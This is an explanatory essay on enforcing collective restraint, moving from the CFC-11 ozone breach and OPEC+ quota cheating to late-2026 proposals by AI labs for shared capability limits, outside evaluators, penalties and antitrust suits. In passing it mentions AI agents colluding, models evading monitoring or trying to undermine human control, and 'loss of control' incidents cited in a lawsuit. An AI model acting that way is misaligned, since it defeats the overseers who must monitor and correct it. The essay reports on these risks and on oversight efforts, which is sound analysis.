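Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning organisation, then approached foam makers in China. Companies in ten provinces told them they were using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matt Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source using air measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. When the wind carried a burst of gas to a station, they used a weather model to trace its origin. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly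 from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The stations could not detect emissions from most of the rest of the world well enough to locate the remainder.

Other members asked China for explanations, and the Chinese government inspected factories, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some of the people behind them. No country imposed trade sanctions on China. In 2019, global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes lower than the annual average for 2014 to 2018, and emissions from eastern China were back to their level before 2013.

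This case does not show that exposure alone is enough to restrain a great power. The gain went to small foam makers, which the Chinese state was strong enough to punish and had little reason to protect when doing so would harm its reputation. A government that profits from a breach, or that cannot control its own industry, would be much less likely to respond this way. Detection was also slow, since the increase had gone on for about five years before anyone published it.

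### Oil quotas and what a member can get away with

Oil exporters limit their output for a different purpose, which is to keep the price up. OPEC+, an alliance between the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries and other producers such as Russia and Kazakhstan, gives its members quotas. For the alliance, overuse means pumping more than the quota, which lets a member earn the high price on extra barrels while the others hold back.

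The alliance measures output by averaging estimates from several independent firms, so members don't have to trust one another's reports. The firms use tanker tracking, satellite images and industry contacts. The alliance also chooses its sources. It stopped using the International Energy Agency's figures in 2022, and in 2025 it replaced two other sources, one of them the US government's energy statistics agency. The estimates have still been good enough so far to show which members are over quota and roughly by how much.

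The official remedy is a compensation plan, in which a country that has pumped too much promises to pump less than its quota until it has made up the difference. In January 2026, four countries promised to increase their combined cuts from 267,000 barrels a day in December to 829,000 by June (Gnana, 2026, *Four Opec+ producers plan to triple compensation cuts by June*). Kazakhstan owed most of these cuts. Its quota for March was 1.569 million barrels a day and its promised cut was 569,000 (Rigzone, 2026, *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries*). This would have limited it to 1 million barrels a day, more than a third below its quota.

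Such a plan is a weak deterrent even if the country follows it. Confiscation deters only if it takes more than the excess, and compensation takes back just the excess, at a later date. A country that needs cash now is in effect borrowing oil from its partners without interest. It may also never make the promised cuts. Foreign oil companies run Kazakhstan's largest fields, for example, and its government has argued that it can't simply order them to reduce output.

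By April, the overproduction Kazakhstan had yet to offset had grown to about 3 million barrels a day, according to *Дефицит, волатильность и компенсации* on the Russian news site Mosregtoday. This figure is apparently the sum of the monthly excesses. The article adds that the alliance stopped publishing compensation plans after war in the Middle East kept much of its members' oil from reaching the market.

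### Saudi Arabia as the punisher

Saudi Arabia can impose a harsher penalty because it can pump far more oil than it usually does. By 1985 it had cut its output to about a quarter of its 1980 level to hold up the price while other members cheated. It then gave up and raised production, and the price fell from about $27 a barrel to around $10 by the summer of 1986. Members went back to quotas that December. In March 2020, after Russia refused to join further cuts, Saudi Arabia increased its output again, and within five weeks the two countries had agreed on the largest cut in the alliance's history. The pandemic was also sharply reducing demand for oil, so they might have reached that agreement without a price war.

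A milder version followed in 2025. From May, the eight countries that had made extra voluntary cuts raised their quotas about three times as fast as planned. Many analysts saw this as Saudi Arabia punishing Kazakhstan and Iraq, although the Saudis also wanted to win back customers. The eight had restored 2.2 million barrels a day by September, a year early, according to Fakti.bg's *OPEC+ freezes oil production quotas in December* (2026).

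Flooding the market is a clumsy way to punish one country. Suppose a large producer raises its output from 9 to 10 million barrels a day, and the price falls from $75 to $65. Leaving aside the cost of pumping, daily revenues change as follows:

| Producer | Output, million barrels a day | Revenue at $75 | Revenue at $65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher | 9, then 10 | $675 million | $650 million |
| Honest member | 2.5 | $188 million | $163 million |
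| Overproducer with a quota of 1.5 | 1.8 | $135 million | $117 million |

The honest member loses as much as the punisher and more than the overproducer. The overproducer still earns more than the roughly $113 million a day it would have earned by keeping to its quota with the price at $75. Cheating would earn it less than that only if the price fell below $62.50. This resembles the price war in Green and Porter's model, except that the members know who cheated and still cannot target the penalty at the cheater.

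Events since 2025 fit this arithmetic. Kazakhstan remained the largest overproducer. The United Arab Emirates, which had spent heavily on new wells and long wanted a bigger quota, left on 1 May 2026, reducing the group that makes the monthly decisions to seven. A member with plenty of spare capacity can earn more by leaving, as long as the others keep supporting the price.

The seven raised their quotas by 188,000 barrels a day in each of the four months to September 2026, then stopped. Less additional oil reached the market than the quotas allowed, because some members could not pump more and others were supposed to be compensating for earlier overproduction, according to Nairametrics' *OPEC+ keeps November oil production unchanged at 31.01 million bpd* (2026). Because the war was holding back exports, supply depended more on pipelines and shipping than on quotas.

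The alliance's members will next fight over their shares of production. On 29 November the alliance adopted an assessment of how much each member could produce over the long term, which it will use to set quotas for 2027. Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* reports that the alliance postponed the quotas until June 2027 and did not publish the national figures. A country with a higher assessed capacity gets a higher quota, so each has a motive to exaggerate, which is presumably why outside consultants do the assessing. In the 1980s, when members were discussing quotas based partly on reserves, several suddenly reported much larger reserves.

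### Good enforcement for a bad purpose

The monitoring and penalties that protect a fishery can also protect a cartel. OPEC+ has independent monitoring, known quotas, a procedure for making amends and a strong member that is willing to lose money to punish cheats. If these worked perfectly, drivers, farmers and airlines would pay more for fuel. The world uses a little over 100 million barrels of oil a day, so a $10 increase in the price per barrel costs buyers about $1 billion a day.

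Cheating can therefore help the public. During the shortage of 2026, Kazakhstan's excess output made up for some of the missing oil, according to Mosregtoday's report. The other members would call this a breach, but a bus company in Kenya would benefit from the diesel. Likewise, when AI agents collude, an agent that breaks the agreement can help the public.

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1974 that a monopolist is the conservationist's friend, because high prices make a resource last longer. High oil prices also reduce carbon dioxide emissions. But OPEC+ sets quotas to suit its members' budgets, and any benefit to the climate is accidental. A carbon tax could reduce oil use just as much while keeping the revenue in the countries that buy the oil.

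Restraint in the mackerel and ozone cases benefits fish buyers and people protected by the ozone layer as well as those who hold back, whereas restraint by oil producers only makes buyers pay higher prices. A group that asks for permission to monitor and punish its own members should have to show whether outsiders would also benefit from its restraint or only bear the cost.

### AI developers discuss limits

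By late 2026, the leading AI companies were discussing restraint of their own. Their incentives resemble those in a commons. A firm that pushes ahead gets the revenue and the lead, while everybody shares the danger if people lose control of what it builds, and a firm that holds back alone may fall behind. Unlike fishing, however, building a stronger model does not deplete a shared stock.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that on 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability,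 with proof of adequate safeguards before a firm passes each one. They also complained that OpenAI has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. They wrote that it had paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

Their proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. It depends on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and researchers often express it as "pretraining loss".

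Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, a rival developer, on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that pretraining loss makes a poor limit by itself. It misses whatever a model learns in the later stage of reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

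| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to manipulate, because a developer could make it look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push firms towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to misbehave. Similarly, when governments limited the number of fishing boats, owners fitted bigger engines.

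Kaplan would therefore also track what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. The choice of measure also matters to the companies because it will decide which of them reaches the limit first. Oil producers face the same question about how to measure capacity.

### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside OpenAI can verify its perplexity figures, which come from the company's internal code, according to the Greek magazine InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that labs are also hard to compare because the score changes with the test data and with how a model divides text into pieces.

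Pauses are no easier to see. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the day training starts. But it concedes that Anthropic had also mentioned a delay in the documents for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

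Outside assessors can see more. In October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, got office space at Anthropic and access broadly similar to that of its own risk staff. They can publish without approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. One of their first findings, the Associated Press reported in November, was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought much of the increase came from AI's help. The period it studied included the day in September when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, and METR warned that the result might hold only for well-specified tasks. Even with these limits, a rival would want to know this kind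 of information before agreeing to hold back.

OpenAI admitted four organisations in November on narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who runs a safety research group, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI answered that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

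### Penalties and the law

Better monitoring does little to deter violations without a penalty. Deterrence requires that p × F, the chance of discovery times the penalty, exceed the gain from a violation. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be set, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Assessors may raise p, but F is so far mostly embarrassment.

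If one lab breaks a limit, the others can retaliate only by dropping their own restraint and racing ahead. Like the Saudi response, this hurts all the parties. But extra oil at least makes petrol cheaper for the public, whereas a race would bring about the danger that the limits were meant to prevent.

Courts can impose penalties, though not yet for passing a capability limit. California sued OpenAI in November over 80 past incidents that the state's attorney general describes as a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

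In another suit, filed on 18 September, people who pay for chatbots accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down. The case rests largely on public statements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an Associated Press story. Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown on 12 September, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI lab DeepMind, each publicly agreed with it the same day. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers will get less for their money. They object only to an agreement among rivals, not to a company slowing down by itself, as Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* notes.

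Their complaint would be strong against an oil cartel. Here its strength depends on what the companies restrict and why. If a limit keeps models out of use when nobody can monitor them, even people who have never bought a subscription benefit. If it mainly spares four rich firms the expense of competing, the plaintiffs have a point. Assessors who can publish their findings would help a court, or anyone else, determine which is the case.

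An agreed penalty would probably be legally riskier than an agreed limit, because American courts are suspicious of competitors who jointly shut out a rival. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, and Altman replied that the companies need not wait for one. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that on 30 November Amodei also called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight. Under such a law, a public authority could punish a breach, so the companies would not have to punish one another.
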